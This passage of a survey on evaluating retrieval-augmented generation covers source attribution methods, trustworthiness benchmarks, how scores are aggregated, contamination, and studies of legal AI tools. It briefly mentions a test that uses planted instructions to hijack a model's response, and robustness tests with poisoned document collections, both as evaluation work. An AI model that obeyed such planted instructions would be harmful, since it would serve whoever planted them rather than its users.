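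Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the tester has to run the model on every combination of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) tested approximations that use only 32, 64 or 100 combinations. They used small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with ten documents per question. They consider these methods promising, but warn that the scores are less accurate and harder to interpret when documents repeat or complete one another.

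### Random removals and their blind spot

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, also saves work by sampling. It usually scores sentences instead of whole passages:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to write its original answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the answer's likelihood from which sentences were present.

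Each sentence's score is its weight in the regression. The regression pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. It therefore needs few samples. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question sets and a set of news articles to summarise. With 32 removals, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and the weight the model's attention gives each earlier token. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi, so they aren't a reliable substitute.

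In the two-passage example, random removals reveal the effect because both passages disappear together about a quarter of the time. Repetition becomes a bigger problem as the number of copies grows. If five sentences all give the date, a random removal takes out all five only once in 32 tries on average. There is about a 36% chance that none of the 32 removals takes out all five, in which case ContextCite would find no cause. News stories and web pages often repeat one another, so this could be common.

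Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping a few removals out of the regression and checking whether it predicts them correctly. They also describe other difficulties. Removing a sentence about Charlie can make "he" in the next sentence refer to John instead. If an answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age may appear to have no source, because the model worked it out from the birth year it had just written.

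*MaxShapley* (2025) deals with repetition using less computation. A language model scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and simple arithmetic then gives the Shapley values, with no need to remove any sources. This would be a sensible way to share payments among publishers, which is the kind of use it is meant for. But the scores measure only how well the sources support the answer, so the two museum pages would share the credit for 1986 even if the model had ignored both.

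### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it used the context. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scores each token of an answer for two such signs.

The context score uses attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens that the head weights most heavily and measures how similar their internal representations are to that of the new token. The parametric score uses feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store much of a model's knowledge. It measures how much such a layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. ReDeEP then combines the scores from selected heads and layers:

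hallucination score = Σ αP − Σ βE

P is the parametric score, E is the context score, and α and β are positive weights fitted to data. The result is high when the model seems to rely heavily on parametric knowledge and little on its context.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. To test whether the relationship was causal, Sun and colleagues added noise to the heads that copy information and amplified the layers that seemed to add the most parametric knowledge. Each change disrupted faithful answers more than the same change to other heads or layers did.

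The best version of ReDeEP for each model distinguished hallucinated answers from faithful ones on RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama 2 7B, 0.82 on Llama 2 13B and 0.75 on Llama 3 8B. The best rival methods got 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71. These figures measure how well ReDeEP predicts RAGTruth's human hallucination labels, which miss many errors, and not whether it correctly identifies where a claim came from. If the model learned in training that the museum opened in 1986 and the *Gleaner* report gives the same date, the answer is faithful whether the model used its memory or the report, so the label can't show which one it used. ReDeEP also doesn't identify a particular passage as the cause.

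van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, investigated what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation in the first place. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other. If this made the model start or stop citing, the copied part mattered.

Whether the model cited the document seemed to depend largely on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", changing the activity at the word "Uganda" was enough to switch the citation on or off. The activity at the point where the model gives its answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suggest that citing and answering may be separate processes in the model. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't trace how the model produced the answer,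 and most of their tests used a single document and simple questions.

### Why causes rarely have an answer key

People can read a passage and label whether it supports a claim, but they can't label which passage caused a model to write the claim, because the text doesn't show this. Researchers therefore evaluate causal methods against substitutes for such labels. Nematov and colleagues use exact Shapley values as the reference for methods that need less computation, but those values depend on a particular way of sharing credit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the effect of removing the top-scoring sentences, which favours methods that define a cause in the same way. When the test removes a single sentence, leave-one-out is the best possible method by definition. If two passages each suffice, removing either one has no effect, so a method gets no credit for finding them.

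Planting evidence lets a tester partly check whether an explanation is correct. Suppose a tester invents a museum and puts its opening date in just one passage. A model that gives the date must have got it from that passage, unless it made a lucky guess, so a good attribution method should rank the passage first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with planted instructions designed to take over the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

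*MemoReason* (2026) shows how such material could form a benchmark. It has separate sets of factual documents, fictitious documents, and documents with altered names or dates, so a tester can compare how a model handles a document that may have been in its training data with how it handles one that can't have been.

Planting evidence makes the problem easier. An invented fact has one possible source, while a real one may be in three passages and the model's training data. A method could find every planted passage and still fail on the real museum question, where the model learned the date in training and two pages confirm it. A tester could reproduce the repetition by planting the same invented fact in several passages. It is harder to build a test with a known correct explanation when the training data and the passages agree, since the model may well have used both.

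### Do explanations help people judge answers?

In Łajewska and Balog's study, explanations led people to choose the better answer more often, with 69 of the 300 judgments switching from the weaker answer to the better one. The study tested three kinds of explanation, each on ten questions, with ten people judging each question. Links for individual statements produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23 and notes on missing information 19. These differences are too small to rank the three kinds, especially as each had its own set of questions.

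The 300 judgments also came from only 21 workers, six of whom completed all five sets of questions and so supplied 60% of the data. As an attention check, workers had to identify which topics each answer covered, and they did so correctly in 425 of 600 cases. Some thought sources were unnecessary for questions of opinion.

The bigger limitation is that every explanation in the study was truthful. The study shows that people will often act on an honest warning, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a convincing-looking citation that doesn't support the claim.

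Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, also aim to help people trust a RAG system to the right degree, but they haven't yet tested their system on people. Their experiment measured how often GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Small-3.1 chose "I don't know" on 90 test items. The items pair each of 30 questions about facts, preferences, opinions and morals with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant context.

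The ordinary RAG prompt produced 106 "I don't know" answers. Adding an instruction to be honest about certainty raised this to 124, and also giving the model a score for how closely the context matched the question raised it to 149. A longer version with two more scores produced 142. (Di Scala and colleagues give the total as 240 runs for each version, but 90 items and two models would make 180.)

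More caution isn't always better. With relevant contexts, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 of the 30 questions under the ordinary prompt and to 12 with the matching score. Many of the questions had no objective answer, so some of this caution was appropriate. But the scores would be a poor guide for users. They measure similarity in meaning, and a passage that dates the museum to 1986 is very similar to an answer that dates it to 1987. Di Scala and colleagues also found that the scores tended to stay around 0.5, since only identical texts score 1. They have built a dashboard that displays the scores and say that a user study should come next.

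That study would need to measure appropriate trust, which means relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust a system isn't enough, because an explanation can make them trust everything more. Suppose 100 answers include 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones, and a company tries out two kinds of explanation:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Good decisions |
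|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 | 66 |
| Polished summary of the sources | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Quotation of the exact evidence | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64 | 76 |

The summary increases trust the most, but people accept more wrong answers with it than without it. The quotation slightly reduces overall trust and helps people reject most errors. Both lead to 76 good decisions, so a single accuracy figure would not show the difference. A hospital would probably prefer the quotation, because accepting a wrong answer about a drug can do more harm than looking up a right one again. A study should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, and include some misleading explanations to see whether people catch them.

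### What a benchmark could measure today

Citation support is ready for benchmarking. ALCE has measured it since 2023, and TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST, also has people assess it. Automatic scoring takes little compute, and the three-sentence museum answer needs only seven classifier checks. Most of the work is in having people label enough examples to show how often the classifier is wrong, and in agreeing on how to treat partial support. Benchmark designers should call the result citation support, since a high score doesn't show that the model used the sources it cited.

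Researchers can benchmark causal attribution on planted evidence, but not yet on ordinary questions. Changing a fact in the passages requires one extra answer per question. ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the original answer, although its runs can be done in parallel and one set covers every statement in the answer. Exact Shapley values for ten passages take 1,024 runs. ContextCite and some Shapley methods also need the answer's probability, which many commercial models don't provide. Methods like ReDeEP need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open models.

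Helping people is the hardest of the three to benchmark, because the result depends on who takes part and what they already know. Łajewska and Balog spent $316 on 600 judgments, which is affordable for one study. But software can't use those judgments to score a new system, as it can use labelled questions. Each new system or style of explanation needs new participants. Crowd workers also may not judge a medical answer as a nurse would. Researchers could still agree on a standard procedure with the same questions, the same mix of right and wrong answers and the same two acceptance rates.

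## Has any benchmark combined the three properties?

None of the strongest candidate benchmarks scores reliability, uncertainty and interpretability together. URAG covers the first two but doesn't test explanations. Nguyen and colleagues call it the first comprehensive benchmark to score accuracy and uncertainty jointly in RAG.

Trust-Score averages scores for supported answers, appropriate refusals and citations, which could generously be read as combining all three properties. But a refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't show how sure the system was of the answers it did give, and a good citation doesn't show that the system took its answer from the cited source.

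The terms a benchmark uses can make it look broader than it is. In *RAGVUE*, a set of automatic RAG metrics, "explainable" refers to explanations of the scores, and "judge calibration" concerns the judge model, not the confidence of the system under test.

### TRC Bench has six scores but none for uncertainty

The broadest candidate is TRC Bench, from *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers posted this survey in September 2024 and have since revised it to include much newer models. Their framework, the Trust-RAG Compass, divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, and TRC Bench tests each with 50 questions.

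| Dimension | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Answer questions from passages that contain plausible errors | Share of answers without the planted false answer |
| Robustness | Answer with 3 passages and then with 10, where both sets include the 2 it needs | Change in F1 |
| Fairness | Say whether it agrees with a gender-biased sentence after reading biased passages | Apparently the share of biased sentences it rejects |
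| Transparency | Write out its reasoning for a question that takes several steps | Share of key facts that appear in its response |
| Accountability | Answer from ten passages and cite them | F1 for citing the passages it needed |
| Privacy | Answer questions about people's email addresses, using emails from managers at Enron | Share of questions it declines |

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, 8 of them commercial and 11 open. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. Here are five of them:

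| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Ministral 3 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.0 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Robustness | +3.3% | −3.2% | +0.4% | −8.0% | −7.5% |
| Fairness | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 46.0 |
| Transparency | 81.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 79.3 |
| Accountability | 86.5 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 60.1 |
| Privacy | 2.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

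The clearest result is on factuality, where every open model repeated the planted error in at least 94% of its answers, while the commercial models did so in 26% to 70%. Smaller differences mean little with 50 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on factuality by one question, and a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's score runs from roughly 60% to 84%.

The robustness score measures only the change in F1, so a model that is usually wrong with 3 passages and just as wrong with 10 looks perfectly robust. To interpret the score, readers also need the underlying F1 scores, which Zhou and colleagues report.

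Zhou and colleagues define transparency to include how the retriever chose its passages, how the model combined them, and which passages each part of the answer came from. Their test checks only whether the model's response contains the key facts needed to answer the question. They listed these facts with help from GPT-4, and an entailment classifier checks the response for each one. For example, if the question is when the home of the singer of "One Love" became a museum, the key facts are that Bob Marley sang "One Love" and that his home became a museum in 1986. A response that includes only the second fact scores 50%.

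This shows whether a reader can follow the steps. But the model may have known both facts from training, and the reasoning it writes down may not be how it reached the answer. The score also doesn't adjust for length, so a longer response has more chances to include a key fact, which could be why the small Ministral model beat GPT-5.4. Zhou and colleagues separately report precision and the number of key facts per statement, which would show whether a response was padded.

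Some of the six scores reward behaviour that other benchmarks penalise. A model has to reject a false passage to score well on factuality, but an answer that repeats the passage would pass a faithfulness test. The fairness prompt asks whether the model agrees with a sentence "based on the provided references", so a model that follows the biased passages loses points for doing what the prompt asked. A model scores well on privacy by refusing to give an address even when the emails contain it, which Trust-Score would count as an unnecessary refusal. Each goal makes sense for some product, but the goals conflict, so a developer has to know what the product is before choosing which to pursue.

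None of the six scores uses the model's confidence, so a model that gives the planted false answer with 99% confidence gets the same result as one that gives it with 51% confidence.

### What "explainable" means in RAGBench

The full title of *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) calls it an "explainable benchmark". It contains about 100,000 examples from 12 existing datasets on biomedical research, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge. Each example has a question, some documents and an answer, usually written by GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4 then labelled which sentences in the documents were relevant to the question, which ones the answer used, and which parts of the answer the documents supported.

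Friel and colleagues turn these labels into four measures, which they call TRACe. Suppose someone asks when the Bob Marley museum opened and where it is, and the retriever returns ten sentences. Four of them help answer the question. The generated answer draws on five, including three of those four.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Share of the context that the answer uses | 5 of 10 (50%) |
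| Relevance | Share of the context that helps to answer the question | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Adherence | Whether the context supports every part of the answer | Yes or no |
| Completeness | Share of the relevant context that the answer uses | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Adherence is faithfulness judged for the answer as a whole. The other measures help an engineer find the fault. Low relevance and low utilization together suggest that the retriever fetches too much, while low utilization alone suggests that the model isn't using the retrieved text well.

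So "explainable" means that the scores help to explain why a RAG system did badly, not that the benchmark tests the explanations a system gives its users. GPT-4 assigns the utilization label from the documents and the finished answer, so the label doesn't show whether the documents caused the answer. Even if the model took the museum's opening date, 1986, from its training data, GPT-4 could still mark the document sentence with that date as used. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless list RAGBench as work on transparency in their survey, which doesn't separate the two meanings of "explainable".

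The evidence for GPT-4's labels is strongest for adherence. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on whether a whole answer to a question about a Jeep manual was supported. For relevance, Friel and colleagues labelled 40 examples themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4 was 78%. Contracts and financial tables may be harder to label than a car manual.

RAGBench is also mainly a test for the tools that score RAG systems. Friel and colleagues trained a small 400-million-parameter model on it, and in many subject areas the model beat the language-model judges they tried. A single accuracy figure for such tools would be misleading, because nearly half of the examples come from two finance datasets in which only about 1% of answers contain hallucinations. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the time on those datasets.

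### DeepTRACE tests whole products

Both benchmarks supply the documents. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead tested nine search and research products as people use them, including versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. It collected their answers to 303 questions, and the sources each answer listed, through the products' websites.

For every answer, they built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it, according to a judge model. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a source that supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. In their example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting pairs, so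 its accuracy is 57% and its thoroughness is 40%.

In August 2025, 12.5% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research mode. These products have changed since then, and the judge's support labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples.

DeepTRACE also scores overconfidence, but it doesn't combine all three properties because the score doesn't measure calibration. The score covers only the 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer is overconfident if it gives only one side and a judge model rates its tone as 5 out of 5 for confidence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues chose this definition because they found it hard to say how confident an answer to an arbitrary question should be. The definition is reasonable for debates,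 which often have no correct answer, but it doesn't compare confidence with correctness.

### What the existing benchmarks cover

The table below adds the main benchmarks from earlier sections and AttributionBench, which tests automatic citation checkers against human labels, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026). *RagChecker* (2024) reports that RAGChecker's scores match human judgments better than other metrics do. A blank cell means a lack of evidence, not a confirmed absence.

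| | Faithfulness | Calibration | Abstention | Citation support | Causal attribution | Human labels | Use by outside developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC Bench | | | Partly (credits some refusals) | Partly (needed passages cited) | | | |
| RAGBench | Yes | | | | | To check GPT-4's labels | |
| DeepTRACE | Yes | | | Yes | | To check the judge | |
| URAG | | Partly (prediction sets) | | | | To check questions | |
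| Trust-Score | Partly (supported correct claims) | | Yes | Yes | | | |
| FACTS Grounding | Yes | | | | | To choose judges | |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Yes | | Partly (reports refusals separately) | | | To train its scoring model | |
| RAGTruth | Yes | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| TRIVIA+ | Yes | | | | | Yes | |
| FaithBench | Yes | | | | | Yes | |
| RAGChecker | Yes | | | | | To check the scores | |
| ALCE | | | | Yes | | To check the classifier | Yes |
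| AttributionBench | | | | Yes | | Yes | |
| DeclineCraft | | | Yes | | | | |

The causal attribution column is empty, and the calibration column has only a partial entry, for URAG. The entry is partial because the size of a prediction set doesn't show whether a system that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. RAGTruth and ALCE, the two benchmarks with clear outside use, are both fairly old, and each covers one property.

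Combining these benchmarks wouldn't fill the gaps, because they need different kinds of output. URAG has a model pick one option from a list, so its output is a single letter, with no claims or citations to check. ALCE and Trust-Score use written answers with citations, which have no ready-made list of options. A combined benchmark would have to collect an answer, a confidence estimate and an explanation for the same question, and score all three.

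### What Ni and colleagues said was missing

In their 2025 preprint, Ni and colleagues reported that RAG robustness had no widely used benchmark and called for tests that combine robustness with uncertainty. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a new version on August 6, 2026. In its abstract, they write that the field lacks "a unified framework" and describe a new analysis of how the dimensions of trustworthiness affect one another. The abstract doesn't repeat the claim about robustness benchmarks, which is best read as a description of the field in late 2024.

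Several robustness benchmarks have appeared since. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) alters both the questions and the documents, using collections whose facts change over time. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) introduces faults into different parts of an agentic system. A fix counts only if it repairs the intended fault without also seeming to repair unrelated ones. For example, a filter for outdated documents shouldn't appear to solve a problem with access permissions. Such faults are worth testing because an answer can be faithful to a document that is out of date, or that the user had no right to see.

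By August 2026, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* could describe robustness tests covering poisoned document collections, reworded questions and conflicts between retrieved text and a model's parametric knowledge. It includes URAG, whose tests with added noise are close to the combination that Ni and colleagues had asked for. But there is little sign that developers have settled on one robustness benchmark.

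### Why a single total can mislead

If a benchmark scored all three properties, its designers would still have to decide whether to combine the scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats advice from Auepora, a 2024 evaluation process, to report separate scores for retrieval and generation and then combine them into one overall measure. *RAGVUE*, by contrast, criticises existing metrics for often reducing different behaviours to one number.

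Systems X and Y are imaginary. Reliability is the percentage of answers that are both correct and supported. The calibration score is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE is the expected calibration error, so System X's ECE of 0.40 gives a score of 60 and System Y's ECE of 0.15 gives a score of 85. Citation support stands in for interpretability because it is the easiest part of interpretability to measure.

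| | Reliability | Calibration | Citation support | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | **80.0** |
| **System Y** | 78 | 85 | 75 | **79.3** | 78.8 |

Both sets of weights are defensible. Equal weights might suit a hospital where staff need to know which answers to check. The second set might suit a travel site, where most people will simply read the answer. If the other two scores share the remaining weight equally, System X wins whenever reliability has a weight above about 56%.

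The ranking can also change when only the calibration scale changes. A system that always reports 50% confidence can't have an ECE above 0.5, whatever its accuracy, so a designer might reasonably make 0.5 the bottom of the scale. The calibration scores would then be 20 for System X and 70 for System Y, and with the 60-20-20 weights, System Y would win by 75.8 to 72.0.

The same thing happens with real scores. On TRC Bench, GPT-5.4 averages 77.5 across factuality, accountability and privacy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 54.2. But a company whose collection contains only public documents could reasonably leave out privacy, and Gemini would then lead 80.3 to 76.2.

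### Profiles with minimum levels

A benchmark could instead publish the separate scores and let users set a threshold for each. If a hospital requires a reliability of at least 75, an ECE of at most 0.25 and citation support of at least 70, System Y passes and System X fails on calibration, however many questions it answers correctly.

DeepTRACE already does something like this. It labels the result on each of its eight measures "acceptable", "borderline" or "problematic", with cutoffs based on a study of users. Separate labels are useful because, in an average, a good result on one measure would partly cancel out a bad result on another. For example, none of the answers that Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave to debate questions counted as overconfident, but 90.2% of its relevant statements had no support in the sources it listed.

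Minimum levels don't rank the systems that pass, and someone still has to choose the levels. If the hospital raised its reliability requirement to 85, both systems would fail. A profile should include AUROC as well as ECE, because a system that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of 0.

Cutoffs also need much larger tests than TRC Bench's. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% and the cutoff is 75%. On a test with 50 questions, it would fail by bad luck about 19% of the time. If it had to meet three such cutoffs and the results were independent, it would pass all three only about 54% of the time. With 500 questions, it would fail a single cutoff less than 1% of the time.

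Even so, a profile seems the better choice for a benchmark that covers all three properties. Users can calculate a total from the separate scores with suitable weights, but they can't recover those scores from a total.

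## Why do scores not carry over to another system, subject or year?

Even a full profile describes only the system tested. If a hospital chooses System Y for its scores and later changes the retriever, model, documents or prompt, it no longer has the system that was tested. Changing the prompt alone sharply reduced GPT-4's correct answers in Peng and colleagues' tests, and the best retrieval method in URAG depended on the dataset.

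### How a better retriever can hide a weaker model

Suppose a retriever finds the right passage for a share h of the questions. A model answers correctly with probability a when it has that passage and b when it doesn't. The system's accuracy is then:

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Take a stronger model that gets 95% of questions right with the passage and 20% without it, and a weaker one that gets 85% and 10%. Here is how they do with two retrievers:

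| | Poor retriever (finds 60% of the passages) | Good retriever (finds 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger model** | 65% | 87.5% |
| **Weaker model** | 55% | 77.5% |

A product that combines the weaker model with the good retriever scores 77.5%, while a rival that combines the stronger model with the poor retriever scores 65%. A customer who wants a finished product should buy the first. But a customer who concludes that the first product contains the better model, and connects that model to their own retriever, will score 10 points lower than they would have with the other model.

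### Fixing the passages or testing the whole system

A tester can remove the retriever's influence by giving every model the same passages, as FACTS Grounding does. If each question comes with the right passage, the two models above score 95% and 85%, so the stronger one ranks first. This component test is easy to repeat and shows which part of a system to improve. It doesn't show how often users will get a right answer, because it leaves out every failure that happens before the model receives the passages.

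Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in tests of Qwen-2.5-7B that the choice of passages also affects the ranking. A benchmark that supplies only clean passages could therefore favour a model that performs poorly on a real search engine's results.

The alternative is to test the whole system, from question to answer, as DeepTRACE does. This captures what users experience, including limits outside the model, such as the maximum question length. But a single score for the system doesn't show what caused a wrong answer, and it can change whenever the vendor updates any part.

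The most informative test would run every model with every retriever, as in the table above. Outsiders can do this with open components but usually not with commercial products. A practical compromise is to test the whole product and save the passages it retrieved, if it shows them, so that someone can check later whether they included the right one.

### When the model already knows the answers

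If a test's answers were in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well without using the passages, even when they are fixed. A faithfulness check won't detect this, because the passages do support the answers.

Let k be the share of answers a model knows from training, and u the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly by reading. If the model always gets the questions it knows right, its score is:

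score = k + (1 − k) × u

| | Known from training (k) | Answered by reading (u) | Score on familiar documents | Score on new documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-informed model** | 80% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| **Careful reader** | 20% | 85% | 88% | 85% |

The well-informed model narrowly wins on familiar documents but would be a much worse choice for a company's private files.

The simplest check is to ask the questions without any documents, as Do Rosario and colleagues did with gpt-5.4. This shows how much a model knows, but not whether it relies on that knowledge when it also has the passage. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this on CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark without retrieval. Each question shows part of a court opinion that cites another case, and the model picks which of five holdings (legal conclusions) the court attributed to that case. The opinions are public, so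 a model might recognise the case instead of reading the extract. Demir therefore made three versions of the questions, one with the names and citations disguised, one with only the citation, and one with the citation removed. The results suggest that models know much of the case law but don't depend on that knowledge to answer.

Scores can also fall on a slightly different test for reasons other than contamination. Demir also replaced the right holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added a "none of these" option. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 88.2% on the original test, but it picked a holding in 37.8% of the questions where none was right. GPT-4o mini did so in 85.6%.

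Benchmark designers have three main ways to keep the answers out of a model's training data, and each has a cost:

- **New documents**, such as the later wiki pages in DeclineCraft, work until a model trains on them. The designers then have to write new questions, and scores from different years no longer come from the same test.
- **Altered documents**, such as those in MemoReason with changed names or dates, can't match what the model learned. But they may contradict it, so the test also measures which source the model trusts.
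- **Private documents** can stay out of training data for years, but outsiders can't check the labels.

Keeping only the questions private, as FACTS Grounding does for some of its prompts, stops models from memorising the answer key, but it doesn't help if the models were trained on public documents that contain the facts.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Scores for legal answers are hard to apply to other places and years. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the source's current status, among other things. An answer can be faithful to a real case and still be wrong because a later court overruled it.

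In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three commercial RAG tools whose makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, but the researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results.

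They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 (kappa = 0.77).

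Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support what it says. Unlike the definition used here, theirs also includes an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case. In one example, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. They call an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave no sources for its main claims.

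| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Magesh and colleagues attribute this to its document collection, which holds only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and no cases or statutes. Its low score for completeness is therefore poor evidence about its language model. Westlaw's answers also had more chances to contain at least one mistake because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

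The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could partly work out what went wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. The two companies would need to fix different problems, which readers can't identify from the overall scores.

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4 too, and its rate was 10 points lower, but the comparison can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the prompt. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows what instructions its tool used.

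### What newer legal tests can and can't update

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw has released CoCounsel, in August 2025, so the 2024 rates don't describe what lawyers use now. Both companies had disputed the study, and Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed a lower rate. Errors still happen. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The cases cited were real, and one lawyer's briefs can't show how common such errors are.

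Newer tests use different questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw's survey tool 58%. Lexis+ AI scored 65% in 2024, but the two scores can't be compared, because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right and would get very few of the open questions in the earlier study.

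STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other two tools. The character limit is a real limit of the product, but it means the 58% doesn't measure how well Westlaw's model reads statutes.

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the researchers searched at once. On 24 questions, they compared a search of all the states with a search of three at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

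The answer key also had errors. It came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, and by that key, STARA wrongly answered "yes" 181 times. Afane and colleagues checked the statutes and found that 135 of those answers were right and the survey had missed the law. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. They didn't fully recheck the commercial tools' answers, so the 92% can't be compared with those tools' 58% and 64%. Some of STARA's remaining errors involved expired rules. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000, and the questions don't specify whether such rules count.

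Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions, which the vendors didn't see beforehand, and people graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

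These results don't show that legal AI improved between 2024 and 2025, since the products, questions and scoring all differ. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the results may leave out weak products. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier than it might be in practice. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes answered from what it had learned in training and got partial credit.

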